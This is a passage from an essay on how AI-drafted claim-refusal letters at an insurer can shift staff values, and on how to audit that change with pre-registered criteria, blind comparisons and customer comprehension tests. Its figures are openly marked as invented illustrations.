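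In *Understanding value change*, van de Poel (2022) treats explaining a change in values and judging it as largely separate tasks. Someone can accept that the contraceptive pill helped to loosen sexual morality in the Netherlands and still welcome the change, regret it or consider it unimportant. Van de Poel lists four possible verdicts: progress, regress, a morally neutral change, and uncertainty about how to judge it. Proof that the vendor's model caused a change therefore doesn't by itself give the insurer a reason to reverse it, because an accidental change could improve the letters.

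### Fixed standards and changing values

On one view, values are fixed standards, and an organization should check whether its conduct meets them. One argument for this view, which Swierstra (2013) attributes to Kant in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, is that if morality could change, we could rightly condemn people today for doing what was their duty yesterday. A practical argument is that if the insurer defines "candor" by how its letters are currently written, it can never find that they lack candor.

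An insurer that took this view would keep its definition from before the rollout, treat the missing explanations as a failure and restore them. This approach is easy to audit and protects customers, who had no say in the change. But the old definition may have been poor, since many customers may never have finished reading the explanations.

Swierstra defends the other main view, that using technology can change morality itself, sometimes for the better. People mostly follow moral routines without thinking. A new technology unsettles a routine, people start to argue about it, and a new routine may form. Offering guests a cigarette was once good manners, but it became shocking after X-rays and statistics revealed the harm. Organ transplants led to a new definition of death, brain death, because doctors needed organs from bodies that were still alive under the old one. Löhr (2026) similarly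 argues in *Do New Technologies Change Our Moral Norms?* that technologies can create situations that existing concepts no longer fully explain. The insurer may face such a situation if a named handler made a decision but a model wrote the reasons for it.

*Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) describes values as tools that people carry over from past experience and test in new situations. When Google launched its camera glasses in 2013, it presented privacy as the wearer's control over their own data. This didn't help people nearby, who couldn't tell whether the glasses were recording them, so they worked out other ideas of privacy. Van de Poel and Kudina call a reinterpretation for one situation "value dynamism" and one that carries over to new situations "value adaptation". At the insurer, handlers might decide after a storm that a one-sentence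 reason and a phone call are candid enough when refusing a claim. If they later applied this standard to all refusals, that would be value adaptation.

An insurer that took this second view would ask what the explanation was for, and whether something else now serves that purpose. The insurer could rationalize almost any change this way. Swierstra also thinks it matters little who solves such problems, but at an insurer it matters a lot, because a shorter explanation saves the company time and leaves the customer to deal with the consequences of not understanding it. People also argued about brain death for years, whereas value drift happens without anyone deciding on it.

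Van de Poel suggests a way to combine the two views. If values are beliefs about what is good, a change in values is justified when new information or experience justifies the new belief. The insurer can ask what its staff know now that they didn't know before the rollout. "Customers understood the shorter letters better" would be a good answer, but "all the drafts look like that" would not. Someone who thinks values are fixed can accept this test too, because the insurer may have learned how to meet its existing values better. Bate and Lloyd likewise call checking compliance with chosen values "necessary but also incomplete".

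### When standardization helps and when it harms

The same disagreement arises over letters that have become more alike. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) mostly warns about standardization but acknowledges its benefits. Too much variety makes it harder for people to coordinate and understand each other, and a standard language can reduce bias against people who use a nonstandard dialect.

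That bias exists in writing too. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), native Japanese raters marked down non-native writing on all three qualities they judged, most severely on fluency. At the insurer, a team leader might send back a clear explanation because its grammar is awkward. This happens less often if every handler starts from a fluent draft. Six language models showed the same bias even though they had no information about the writer. An AI judge could therefore also underrate old letters by non-native handlers and make the new ones look better than they are.

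Research papers offer weaker evidence of a benefit. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) found that AI-assisted papers more often had first authors from places where English isn't the main language. AI may have helped these authors publish, or they may simply use it more. But *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) points out that this help can reinforce the prevailing style as a test of legitimacy. A handler who writes awkwardly without AI might then face more prejudice than before. People who never use a model can also feel pressure to conform. In Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Sourati describes feeling pressure to match the people around him because their way of speaking would seem more credible.

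One argument against standardization is that it removes information. Sourati and colleagues report that a writer's age, personality and politics are harder to predict from text that a model has polished. This protects privacy, but it can also hide early signs of Alzheimer's disease, such as dropped function words. In a claims file, a team leader may be able to tell from a hesitant sentence that the handler was unsure, and polishing the draft would remove that signal.

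Sourati and colleagues are also concerned about reasoning, and cite research in which groups of people who thought differently from one another outperformed groups of the most able individuals. In another study they cite, GPT-4o had to classify vehicles, most of which followed a simple rule. Step-by-step reasoning made it four times slower to learn the correct labels because it overlooked the exceptions. GPT-4o is an old model, but a claims department also has to notice exceptions. Their article is an opinion piece, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tracked the long-term effects on how people think.

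These arguments mostly apply to different parts of a letter. The insurer can standardize what every customer needs, such as the clause, the deadline and the appeal route, and still expect handlers to work out for themselves why each claim failed.

### A review procedure

The people who judge the new letters may also have changed their standards. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes how people's criteria for recognizing something depend on how common it is. Those criteria may become either stricter or more lenient when it is rare. That research concerns visual judgments, but readers who rarely see a full explanation could plausibly shift too, in a direction the insurer can't predict. Every review should therefore use the same mix of old and new letters.

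One person should be responsible for the decision and sign a written reason for it. Otherwise, everyone may assume somebody else has approved the new style. This person shouldn't have a target for drafting speed, because that would give them a reason to approve shorter letters.

**Criteria and thresholds should be written down before anyone sees the results.** In the three studies in *Constructed Criteria*, participants chose between male and female applicants for stereotypically male or female jobs. They redefined the job's requirements to match the credentials of the applicant whose gender they preferred. The discrimination disappeared when they committed to criteria before learning the applicants' gender. A manager who likes the new letters could similarly decide afterward that brevity had mattered all along. But people who have already adapted may write lenient criteria, so the insurer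 should start from its pre-rollout definitions and record a reason for every change to them. A threshold, such as a 10-point fall in customers' understanding, stops reviewers from dismissing a large fall because they have become used to it.

The insurer can have current staff write new letters for old claims in the usual way, then have judges compare each one with the original without knowing which is which. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, had 556 people and 13 AI models choose which of two passages better matched a literary style. The French writer Raymond Queneau wrote one passage, and GPT-4 wrote the other.

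| Share who chose the AI passage | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Both people and models favored whatever was labeled as human. At the insurer, labels could bias judges in either direction, since some staff may dislike AI and others may be proud of the new tool. Even without labels, judges may recognize the model's style, so the insurer should ask them afterward to guess which letter was new. If most guess correctly, their attitudes to AI could have affected the result.

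Deployers can ask several groups to judge the change, since each group may be biased in a different way. Long-serving staff know the work but may have adapted to the new letters or be attached to the old ones. People hired after the rollout aren't used to the old letters, so if they prefer them, nostalgia can't be the reason. Customers haven't absorbed the office's norms, though they may be used to AI writing from elsewhere.

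The insurer should report each group's judgments separately. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 trained writers and 131 other people compared literary passages by humans and AI. The trained writers preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time when the AI had only a prompt, but the AI passage 62% of the time when the model was fine-tuned on the author's books. The other judges consistently preferred AI. These judges mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while the writers looked at voice and how the details served the whole. Some writers who learned that they had chosen AI text began to question their own criteria for good writing, which is another reason to fix the criteria before judging begins and not reveal the sources until it is over.

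The insurer should also test whether customers understood the letter, because they can prefer a smoothly written letter without understanding it. Suppose 800 past customers each read a letter with the personal details changed, half of them an old version and half a new one. They answer two questions, then see the other version and choose the one they prefer.

| Invented results | Old letters | New letters |
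|---|---|---|
| Preferred by staff hired before the rollout | 44% | 56% |
| Preferred by staff hired after it | 35% | 65% |
| Preferred by customers | 49% | 51% |
| Customers who can say why the claim failed | 78% | 61% |
| Customers who know how to contest the decision | 70% | 84% |

With the new letters, customers' understanding of the reason fell by 17 points (95% interval about 11 to 23), well past the threshold. The insurer would have approved the letters anyway if it had asked only its staff. Customers' knowledge of how to appeal rose by 14 points, so the insurer should restore the explanation and keep the new paragraph about appeals.

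**Recording dissent.** Judges should write down their verdicts before they discuss them. Otherwise, they might approve the new letters only because each wrongly thinks the others like them. Van de Poel calls this "pluralistic ignorance", and the matching game can reveal the same mistake. Dissenters may also be the last people who remember why the old standard existed. The record should include what they expect to go wrong, such as more customers phoning to ask for a reason, so the next review can check whether they were right.

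### Choosing a response

The deployer's response should depend on what caused the change as well as whether it is unwanted. For example, if handlers are writing less because of a new quota, switching models won't help.

| What the evidence shows | Response |
|---|---|
| The vendor changed a setting, such as reasoning effort | Restore the setting, or ask the vendor to do so |
| The model's default never suited these letters | Change the house prompt and repeat the steering test |
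| Handlers still value full explanations but have lost practice | Keep some letters unaided |
| Prompts don't work and the vendor won't help | Change vendor, after checking that the replacement doesn't have the same fault |
| A quota or template caused the change | Change the quota or template |
| The new letters meet the criteria better | Adopt the new norm openly |

If writing a letter unaided takes 15 minutes longer, having each of the 480 handlers write one a month adds 120 hours of work a month. One a week would take up about three full-time jobs. It would take less time to have handlers write down their reason for refusing a claim before they see a draft. Neither delaying the use of AI in this way nor showing people how a model has changed their work has yet been proven to preserve independent thinking, but Sourati and colleagues suggest researching whether they do.

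Fixing the model may not return staff to their earlier way of writing. Six months after any response, the insurer should again collect letters that handlers write unaided. If the model's drafts now explain the clause but the unaided letters still don't, the insurer may need to retrain the handlers or correct their beliefs about what colleagues expect.

Adopting a norm openly means adding it to the style guide, with the date, the reason and what the insurer is giving up. The insurer should tell staff about the decision and keep the old baseline, so that it can reverse the decision at a later review if the expected benefits don't appear.

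### Objections to auditing norms

One objection is that the audit is surveillance. Van de Poel and Kudina give the example of glass office doors, which create an expectation of transparency but also reduce privacy and make employees feel watched. An audit could have the same effect. The safeguards agreed for the baseline also apply here, but a written promise means little if staff have good reason to distrust management. In that case, the insurer should use only volunteers and invented claims, and let staff representatives hold the data.

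**It costs too much for small firms.** The review above would cost $7,600, at an assumed $5 per customer plus 60 hours of staff time at $60 an hour. A small firm could instead have two people each read 30 old and 30 new letters in random order, which would take 10 hours in total and cost $600 at five minutes a letter. This smaller review would almost always detect a fall from 90% to 50% in the share of letters that give a reason, but would usually miss a fall to 75%. That may be enough for a firm that sends few refusals. A firm that uses AI only for routine confirmations probably doesn't need a review at all.

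The most serious objection is that criteria written before the rollout favor whatever people valued then. Swierstra observes that supporters and critics of a new technology both tend to judge it by current morality, and rarely consider that morality might improve. The new letters may have a virtue that nobody thought to list, such as being easy to read aloud to a relative. Reviewers should therefore be able to propose new criteria after reading the letters, but the insurer should test those criteria on a fresh set of letters. If the new letters also do better on that set, and customers say the difference matters to them, the insurer has a good reason to change its standard.
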